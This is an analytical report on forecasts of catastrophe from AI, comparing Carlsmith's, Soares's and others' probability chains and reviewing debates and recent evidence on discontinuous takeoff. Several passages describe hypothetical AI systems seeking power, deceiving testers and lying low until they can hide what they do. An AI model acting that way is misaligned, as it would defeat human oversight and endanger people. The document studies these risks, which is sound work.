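The people who appeal most to uncertainty often use it to reach a reassuring conclusion. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could have predicted the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction through AI is a distant possibility like every other future, and that society should therefore go ahead. In his essay replying to Cowen, Alexander calls it the safe uncertainty fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. His own estimate was 33 per cent, so he was not defending near-certainty either.

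He imagines astronomers who spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, or traders who need uranium, and one could list a hundred such possibilities. If "the aliens kill everyone" is one of the hundred, its probability is not therefore 1 per cent, because the items are not equally likely or equally specific. Otherwise, someone could halve the estimate just by listing another hundred. The argument from atoms makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

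On the odds scale, an estimate of 0.1 per cent is lower than the researchers' median of 10 per cent by a factor of 111. This makes it somewhat closer to the median than an estimate of 95 per cent, which is higher by a factor of 171. An estimate of 0.01 per cent is much further away, at a factor of 1,111. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave 0.01 per cent to something that then happened would receive a penalty of 9.2, twice the penalty for a wrong forecast at 99 per cent.

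The mixture formula makes low estimates even harder to justify. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An AI optimist might have a model that rules out catastrophe altogether, but accept the researchers' 10 per cent if the model were wrong. She must be 99 per cent sure of the model to keep her total at 0.1 per cent, and 99.999 per cent sure to keep it at one in a million.

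Past technologies have not killed everyone, which gives some support to low estimates of the risk from AI. Langosco accepts about 0.1 per cent as a sensible first reaction from somebody who has heard of the problem but not yet looked into it. Once that person has examined the arguments for catastrophe, a low estimate is only as justified as their reasons for rejecting those arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer no estimate of their own, but they treat overestimates and underestimates of the risk differently. They mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this possibility aside because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That is a defensible rule about who owes the public an explanation, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is. They still go on to claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably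 make extinction more likely. One reader asked how they could know that if forecasts about AI are as unreliable as they say.

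## Whether catastrophe needs many things to go wrong or survival needs many things to go right

An argument is conjunctive if every step in it has to hold, and disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough. Many events can be described either way, because "all of these happen" is false exactly when at least one of them doesn't happen. For example, a burglar who wants a painting must get past the lock, the alarm and the guard, while the museum needs only one of them to stop him.

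People who reject the near-certain forecast tend to list what must happen before AI can cause a catastrophe, whereas Soares and his colleagues at MIRI list what must go right for humanity to survive. Each added requirement lowers the product of the probabilities, so a long list makes either outcome look unlikely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a detailed list of what catastrophe requires, although he wrote it to explain why the risk worried him. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers only misaligned AI systems that seek power, and only the period up to 2070. He gives each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true. Soares put his own figures on the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

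| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at some important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems of this kind are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
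| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% |

Carlsmith rounds his product to 5 per cent and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 per cent, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises. He was never confident in the original figures, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

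The total is low partly because of the deadline. Someone who is now certain that developers can and will build such systems, but keeps the other 2021 figures, gets 9.9 per cent.

The two premises at 40 per cent lower the total probability most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but he was much less sure that it would be difficult to build one that only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary tests should expose many bad systems unless those systems deceive the testers. As for the loss of human power, he thought the world might still recover from a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas.

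Soares differs from Carlsmith most on the same two premises, by 50 and 55 percentage points. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for those two and kept his own for the other four, his total would rise from 5 to 27 per cent. Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish after the first team has a capable enough AGI and before somebody deploys one, though not harder than anything engineers have ever done. He compares the hope that it will be easy to a programmer's hope that "maybe my code won't have bugs". He also thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the world would seldom get the smaller disaster as a warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this last point and considered revising his figure to reflect a closer link between the two kinds of disaster.

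Even Soares's own figures do not reach 95 per cent. In a shorter version of the argument, he gave its three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He said most of the remaining hope came from the possibility that AGI will take longer than he expects. Without the timing premise, the longer version gives 81 per cent and the shorter one 90 per cent. Soares said his true estimate was higher, partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises and partly because he distrusted the method.

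### The multiple-stage fallacy

If catastrophe depends on six premises, each 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, its probability is about 53 per cent. For that probability to reach 95 per cent, the premises would have to average about 99.1 per cent (the sixth root of 0.95). Few people could claim that much confidence in one disputed forecast, let alone six. Pessimists answer that almost anything looks improbable when it is broken into a long chain of premises.

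Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at an overall chance of 2 per cent, but Trump survived all six.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's account of three mistakes forecasters make when they break an outcome into stages. They don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they suppose the earlier ones have happened. They overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage. They also favour middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the total towards zero. Soares calculates that a forecaster who is "reasonably uncertain" about every step ends up near 1 in 8 with three steps and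 1 in 64 with six. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Soares's own total fell from 77 to 69 per cent when he went from three premises to six, a fall he had predicted before doing the sum.

An invented example shows how much failing to update on earlier steps can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that the pessimists understand AI well. If they do, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95 per cent chance of happening, and if they do not, each has a 30 per cent chance. Any step considered on its own therefore has a 62.5 per cent chance, and multiplying six of those gives 6 per cent. The correct probability that all six happen is 37 per cent, because each step that happens makes it more likely that the pessimists are right. Once the first few have happened, they are probably right, and after five, the chance of the sixth is 95 per cent.

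Even here, the corrected estimate is far below 95 per cent. A conclusion that needs every step cannot be more probable than its least likely step, however closely the steps are connected. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and that AI cannot cause a catastrophe unless it is, cannot reasonably put the chance of catastrophe above 40 per cent. A forecaster who puts it at 95 per cent must therefore give at least 95 per cent to every step she considers necessary.

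How many steps are indispensable depends on what is being predicted. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating her, shortly after she wins the lottery. Multiplying those probabilities is not a fallacy. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has about three separate parts (AGI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it) and that reasonable people can doubt each for largely unrelated reasons. He also doubts that more than half of the risk comes from scenarios that don't require all six of his premises. If he is right, including those scenarios would at most double his total.

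### The chain on the other side

Carlsmith had tried to correct for his framing by restating his premises as ways things might turn out fine. Soares points out that survival still needs only one of the original premises to fail, so a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe becomes a 95 per cent chance of survival. He argues that a fair test would also include a chain of premises that must all hold for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who approach alignment seriously and competently. A forecaster who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would give humanity a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares offers the figures as an illustration and does not endorse them.

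The choice of chain makes an enormous difference to how demanding a near-certain forecast is:

| Number of steps | If catastrophe needs every step, each must average | If survival needs every step, each need only average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% | 22% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 37% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 47% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 74% |

Every row gives a 95 per cent probability of catastrophe. If survival requires six steps to go well, a forecaster can think each one more likely than not to do so and still be almost certain of disaster. This is why the MIRI authors do not think their forecast takes unusual confidence. It also means they have to show that survival needs every step.

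Carlsmith's reply argues that people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it is easy. Each such exception adds to the chance of survival, but simply multiplying the probabilities of the supposed requirements for survival leaves them all out.

The fullest version of the survival chain is in a 2022 post by Soares (as So8res). It has three main requirements. First, the world must be in a state where somebody can use AGI to make things better, which means that a workable strategy exists, a leading organisation accepts it and has time to carry it out, and governments do not get in the way. Second, researchers must solve technical alignment, noticing every lethal problem far enough ahead and doing much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organisation that reaches AGI first must behave well internally.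 Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not split into rival groups or leak the technology.

Soares names about fifteen requirements, counting the smaller items. If they were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being met, humanity would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of meeting them all. But they are not all strictly necessary. He grants that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor coordination between countries.

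The list also matters only if an AGI that nobody has carefully aligned would destroy the world. Soares treats this as the default. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure of it, gives humanity a 3.5 per cent chance of survival if it is true, and expects no catastrophe if it is false. Her total is 77 per cent, and adding fifty more requirements could not raise it above 80. A forecast based on a survival chain therefore depends mostly on a single premise about how AI systems behave by default, and a forecaster at 95 per cent has to be at least that sure of the premise unless she has some other reason to expect disaster.

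Rob Bensinger defends the same structure in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He gives ten reasons for pessimism and says people could probably deal with any one alone. But he also reduces the core worry to three claims: that AI will far surpass humans in science and engineering, which gives it a decisive advantage; that nobody is on course to know how to give such an AI the intended goal; and that AI systems with unintended goals tend to seek control of all resources.

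The argument for catastrophe needs all three claims to be true, though a single claim can come true in several ways. An AI could overtake human scientists through speed, mathematical ability or access to more hardware. MIRI argues that any of these advantages would be enough, and that AI would stay at the human level for years only if none of them made much difference. That is a good reason to be confident that AI will surpass humans, but it doesn't support the claim about unintended goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the leading defences of that claim and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument. The three claims must average 98.3 per cent probability for the chance that all are true to reach 95 per cent, so even moderate sympathy for Thorstad's objection would bring the forecast below near-certainty. Bensinger himself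 calls the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless".

### Four survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from a shorter argument in their paper *AI Survival Stories* (2025). It has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, and the paper distinguishes two ways in which each might be:

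- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Some AI systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these four stories is enough for survival, so catastrophe requires all of them to fail. For catastrophe to be 95 per cent likely, each story must have, on average, about a 98.7 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. A forecaster who gives a ban a 6 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe, and the other three stories no chance, puts catastrophe at 94 per cent.

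A conditional forecast like the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes that somebody has built superintelligence, which rules out the first two stories. That leaves benign goals and effective oversight, each of which must fail with a probability of about 97.5 per cent.

| Chance of each story coming true if the earlier ones fail | Catastrophe, all four stories open | Catastrophe, if superintelligence exists |
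|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 95% | 97% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 5% | 81% | 90% |
| 10% | 66% | 81% |
| 25% | 32% | 56% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |

Near the top of the table, small changes in the probability given to each story change the estimate a lot. Someone who gives each story a 1.3 per cent chance and someone who gives each 10 per cent would both call every story unlikely, but the first would put humanity's chance of survival at 5 per cent and the second at 34 per cent.

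### How much of the dispute is about multiplying

In 2025 a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and put the probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 per cent. Harms reproduces the calculation in his reply. Bentham's Bulldog lists five ways out and gives each a chance of working if the others have failed:

| Way out | Chance that it works |
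|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers find better methods that do | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many steps. He thought the failure of one AI safeguard was only weak evidence about the others, compared with Trump's survival of three stages, which would have been strong evidence that Trump could survive the rest.

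Harms replies that the argument states its condition but doesn't consistently apply it. Several of the reasons for expecting better methods to work involve training the AI further, even though that stage assumes training has already failed. He also thinks the hope of a shutdown depends on five steps of its own. An AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and they must then keep the technology banned more or less for good. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the shutdown has a chance of about one in three. The list also omits some catastrophes, including a slow loss of influence to AI systems that outcompete people.

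Harms later added that he may have misread the review's references to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of an AI's answers. He had taken them to mean that method alone, but Bentham's Bulldog may have meant the usual alignment methods in general. On that broader reading, it is even harder to see what the better methods could add once the usual ones have failed.

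Granting these objections raises the estimate to about four times the original figure, which is still far from near-certainty. If the chance that better methods work falls from 70 to 30 per cent, the estimate rises to 6 per cent. If the chance of a shutdown also falls to one in three, it rises to 10 per cent. Even if nothing after ordinary training could prevent catastrophe, the estimate would be only 27 per cent, because Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70 per cent chance of working. Most of the gap between him and the MIRI authors comes from a disagreement about how AI systems turn out by default, which more careful multiplication can't settle.

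Harms would replace the five stages with two questions: whether anybody builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if somebody does. Regrouping alone does not change the result. The original figures imply a 2.9 per cent chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists, and multiplying that by the 90 per cent chance of building it gives the same 2.6 per cent total. But the shorter version lets people see the 2.9 per cent and ask themselves whether they believe it. Harms thinks that anyone who puts that probability below 5 per cent is overconfident or uninformed. He guesses that Yudkowsky would put it at about 99 per cent if superintelligence came without a breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky does not endorse any such number.

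### When the ways of surviving fail together

All of these calculations depend on how the steps are connected. A common cause makes survival more likely if several things must all go right, and less likely if any one of them would be enough. Suppose three things each have a 40 per cent chance of going right. If survival needs all three, its chance is 6 per cent when they are independent and 40 per cent when one underlying cause decides them all. If any one would be enough, the chance is 78 per cent when they are independent and 40 per cent when they share a cause.

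So8res accepts that the requirements for survival are connected, mainly through the world's general competence. A society that can solve one of the problems can probably solve the others, so humanity's chances are better than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. He admits that listing more problems can never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. But he thinks that chance is low, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. He says the only known factor that could overturn his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much better at handling AGI than it seems to be at everything else.

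The same link weakens the optimist's argument from the number of ways to survive. In the following example, each way has a 20 per cent chance of working. In the right-hand column, none can work unless the world is competent, which has a probability of 25 per cent. If it is competent, each has an 80 per cent chance of working.

| Number of ways to survive | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if they depend on competence |
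|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 41% | 75% |
| 10 | 11% | 75% |

Going from two ways of surviving to ten hardly changes the right-hand column, because in an incompetent world all ten fail. A forecaster can therefore justify a high estimate without being almost certain about each one separately. But nearly all of her confidence then has to come from the common cause. To reach 95 per cent in this example, she would need to be about 95 per cent sure that the world is incompetent in the relevant way, and also that no way of surviving works without competence.

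Carlsmith's reply to Soares gives a reason to doubt that survival always depends on society responding well. How hard alignment is has no obvious connection with how long AGI takes or how well society responds. If ordinary training happens to produce harmless systems, the world survives even if society handles AI badly. The strongest link Carlsmith could find between these questions was in the forecaster's own beliefs, since Yudkowsky would be more likely to be right about the rest if he turned out to be right about one. Someone who is certain that society will mishandle AI, but gives a 10 per cent chance to a lasting scientific barrier to AGI and, failing that, a 10 per cent chance to alignment being easy, would put the probability of catastrophe at 81 per cent.

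## What a discontinuous takeoff is and how plausible it is now

The mainstream expectation that weaker AI systems will give warning of dangerous ones fails if takeoff is discontinuous. To estimate how likely that is, it helps to be careful with words, because people who talk about a "fast takeoff", a "hard takeoff" or "foom" may have any of four things in mind:

- speed, meaning how long takeoff lasts in calendar time;
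- a jump in capability far above the earlier trend;
- a jump in real-world impact, such as a sudden change in the economy or in military power;
- a lead by one group, which gets so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it or its AI system.

A takeoff is discontinuous only if capability jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures such jumps by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

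### Fast growth without a jump, and a sudden impact without one

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold rise, then take just under two years, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. This takeoff is extremely fast, but capability follows the same curve throughout. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post that tries to separate speed from discontinuity, calls this kind of growth continuous but fast. It gives some warning, though most of it comes while little seems to be happening. After eighteen months capability has risen only fourfold, and the remaining 256-fold rise takes about six months.

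The same curve can give one group a huge lead. A competitor three months behind has half the leader's capability after 21 months. By the end of the tenth doubling, it is still three months behind but has less than a hundredth of the leader's capability.

Whether something counts as a jump can depend on which growth curve the observer expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts found that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been speeding up in the way just described.

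A sudden impact can also come from steady progress. Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but they did not break the record until one could fly the whole way nonstop. It crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel very fast to get that far, so anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted a sudden change in warfare.

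AI could work like this. If a system needs a certain level of skill to design a new weapon or reliably deceive its operators, steady improvement might make no visible difference until the system reaches that level. People would then have warning only if they knew which measure to watch and roughly where the threshold was.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The two best-known positions come from a debate in September 2021. Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, and the two then argued about it directly.

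Christiano's main argument is that valuable technologies arrive first in poor versions. If somebody can build a very capable AI system, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one earlier, and it would already have been very valuable. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that can make large profits from the worse system has a strong incentive to build it without waiting for a better one. He made a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be obvious. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

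Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be precursors, but he argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. His standard example of a small difference in design having a very large effect is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission sets off a certain number of others on average. If that number is 0.999, one fission leads to about a thousand in all and the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and after 10,000 generations it is about 22,000 times as large.

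He saw several such thresholds. An AI would lie low if it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, but act if it could hide everything. Regulators might keep useful but limited systems off the market for years. World output would then grow at its ordinary rate until a much more powerful system killed everyone, and Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen. An AI might also suddenly become able to improve its own design without running out of ideas.

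Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Alexander mostly agrees. He points out that AI tools already speed up human researchers a little, and that laboratories already have junior staff who can do much of the work but not all of it. Nuclear reactions die out when they lose too many neutrons, but he could find no equivalent in AI research that would stop a system from improving itself slowly. Self-improvement is therefore a good reason to expect growth to become fast, but it produces a jump only if AI systems go abruptly from being unable to improve themselves to being able to keep doing so.

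Yudkowsky's best example is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are much like human brains, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so some easy improvements in those abilities went unused. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would pick up such improvements early. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that a small change to a brain can bring a very wide range of new abilities. It does prove that such changes are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI developers will come across one suddenly after years of searching for one.

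The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky was hard to settle because they expected much the same near future. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to end in a sudden jump. Years of smooth progress therefore count against Yudkowsky only where he predicted something else.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts studied the history of technology to find out how unusual a jump in AI would be. It started with about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been discontinuous, many from people who answered its questions on social media (AI Impacts, 2019). It then examined 38 measures of progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

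| What AI Impacts found in 38 trends | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with one of at least 100 years that clearly broke with a well-established trend | 12 (32%) |
| Separate events behind those clear breaks of at least 100 years | 10 |

The ten events include the first great pyramid in Egypt, two telegraph cables under the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons released energy so much more efficiently than earlier explosives that they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Grace lists several likely reasons. The weapons relied on newly discovered physics, they needed a critical mass of material, the American government spent a huge sum on them, and nobody understood that they were possible until it was already worth trying to build them at great expense. AI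 differs at least on the last point, since companies have openly pursued AGI for years.

The study also looked at two cases from AI. Chess programs showed no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, though there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps and calls its 32 per cent a loose upper bound, though people sometimes quote it as the chance that a technology will jump. To get a fairer sample, *a prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and sorted them by judgement. Twelve of them, or 24 per cent, seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the figure falls to 8 per cent. The post suggests about 30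 per cent for AI, partly because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. Commenters disputed that GPT-3 was a jump, since it had followed a trend that its developers had already measured.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that even the corrected figures were hard to interpret, because some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields containing many technologies, and most broad fields have probably had a jump somewhere. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of the entries and found jumps in three.

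A larger difficulty in applying these figures to takeoff is that they cover the whole history of a technology, while a discontinuous takeoff is a jump at one particular stage. The post's guess is that if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, it has about a 2 per cent chance of doing so each year. Combined with the 30 per cent, this gives only about a 5 per cent chance of a jump in any one decade. The post adds that its rates may hold only while humans do the research.

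### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, thinks such comparisons miss what is coming. In the first of two posts, Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a takeoff that has all four features at once. His argument has five steps:

1. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, however much developers extend them. They owe most of their power to imitating human writing, which carries them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not far past it.
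2. A different and simpler learning method can do it. The human brain is the proof, because its basic design fits into a fairly small genome and still allows people to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign.
3. The new method will need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level, which is about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022.
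4. Once the method starts to look impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take somewhere between nothing and 30 person-years of research. Most of the work comes earlier, because a system that can't copy human knowledge has to build up its understanding from scratch, and whatever lets it reach human level will take it further.
5. The last stage will therefore take no more than about two years, and possibly a single training run. Superintelligence could arrive before anybody has put the new method to practical use, in a world otherwise much like today's.

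Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, though he thinks it would shorten an already short takeoff. He also thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups could use it, so one group would get ahead by being slightly earlier than the rest.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, though he names a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve despite a million-dollar prize.

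In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's language model, Claude, released what Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, calls a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, treats the problem as solved and reports that Anthropic has shortened the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds, it supports Byrnes's point that an old problem can be solved suddenly. But Claude's role would count against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming tools.

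His second step is stronger than his third and fourth. The brain shows that a compact learning method can reach human intelligence, but not that the first version people build will run on a gaming card or that they will need only a few years to improve it. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some bottleneck that lets a system become impressive but then holds it back for years, and he can't think of one. His argument has some weight, but engineers often meet bottlenecks they hadn't thought of.

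### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied under the post with several estimates. They are easy to misquote because each refers to a precisely defined event.

| Event | Greenblatt's estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips (Nvidia processors for data centres) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI | About 3% |
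| A new method or a burst of better algorithms causes a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| A jump of that size at any point before extremely capable superintelligence | About 20% |
| Language models are the main route to fully automated AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035 | About 65% |

In giving the 3 per cent, Greenblatt also assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back, for instance because of regulation. He said he would raise the figure slightly out of respect for people who disagree. His claim is much narrower than that of Byrnes, who allows up to two years for the last stage, so someone could accept the 3 per cent and still give Byrnes's general picture a fair chance. The 20 per cent includes the 10 per cent, which leaves about ten percentage points for a first jump of that size after AI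 has taken over its own development.

Greenblatt's reasons are similar to Christiano's. He expects computing power to drive progress, so that new abilities appear first in systems that use a lot of it, and he expects clumsy versions to come before good ones. He also described how takeoff could be very fast without a new method. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) currently improves an AI system by about one standard deviation of human ability. If that rose to four to six standard deviations, AI could pass through the whole human range in months or perhaps weeks.

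Greenblatt thought the heavy investment in AI was evidence for a gradual takeoff, because gradualists had predicted it. The older theory of a sudden takeoff implied almost nothing about investment, and Yudkowsky had expected AI to have little economic effect before takeoff. Greenblatt put the strength of this evidence at roughly 2 to 1, which would lower a 50 per cent probability of a sudden takeoff to 33 per cent, but a 95 per cent probability only to about 90.

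Byrnes had already rejected this kind of argument in an exchange with Christiano. He thinks a technology other than language models will cause the takeoff, so their commercial success is no more evidence about takeoff than about plate tectonics. Christiano answered that Byrnes must still expect the impact of language models to level off at some point, because otherwise they would transform the world before the other technology arrived. Each increase in what they can do rules out some of the points where their impact could have leveled off. That seems right, and it means that Byrnes's view loses a little support each year that language models keep improving.

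### What has happened since

Epoch AI, an AI research group, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Since September of that year, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch's September 2026 analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is close to the trend. A jump worth two years of progress, the size Greenblatt had in mind, would have added nearly 30 points at once. The index is the most direct evidence available on discontinuity, and it shows no jump of that size so far.

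Single tests can give a very different impression. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments that humans can all solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the like-for-like comparison. The test was new, so there was no earlier trend to depart from, although the rise looks like a leap. The odds of success rose about 86-fold in the four months to late July, or roughly threefold a month, and then about fourfold in the next six weeks, a slightly slower rate. Three results can't establish a trend, but these are compatible with rapid improvement without a jump.

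OpenAI has also published how well its successive models predict text before it trains them for particular uses. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI proposed this measure, called perplexity, as a way to track progress across the industry. Perplexity could reveal a jump in the underlying technology, but it would be a poor warning of a jump in impact because, as the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out during the earlier debate, you can't tell from a particular score which abilities a model with that score will have.

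In September 2026 Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. In November METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because on METR's central figures AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

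*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Similar forecasts have reached the general press. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligence is possible as early as next year.

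The futurist Ramez Naam set out a sceptic's view of self-improving AI in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He thinks such forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. His later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The essay has no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not released any.

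Neither side of this dispute has shown whether takeoff will be discontinuous. If Lifland and colleagues are right, takeoff may be very fast and still continuous. If Naam is right, it is further off but could still be discontinuous. Slow progress in real work could even precede a sudden impact. An AI system saves limited time as long as people have to check everything it produces. Once errors become rare enough to skip the checks, the savings rise sharply.

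The METR estimate is evidence against one kind of jump. Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires AI to contribute little to its own improvement until it passes a threshold. Instead, AI seems to have gone from helping slightly to helping a good deal while still needing human researchers, as Christiano predicted. There could still be a threshold further on, but the range where it could lie has narrowed.

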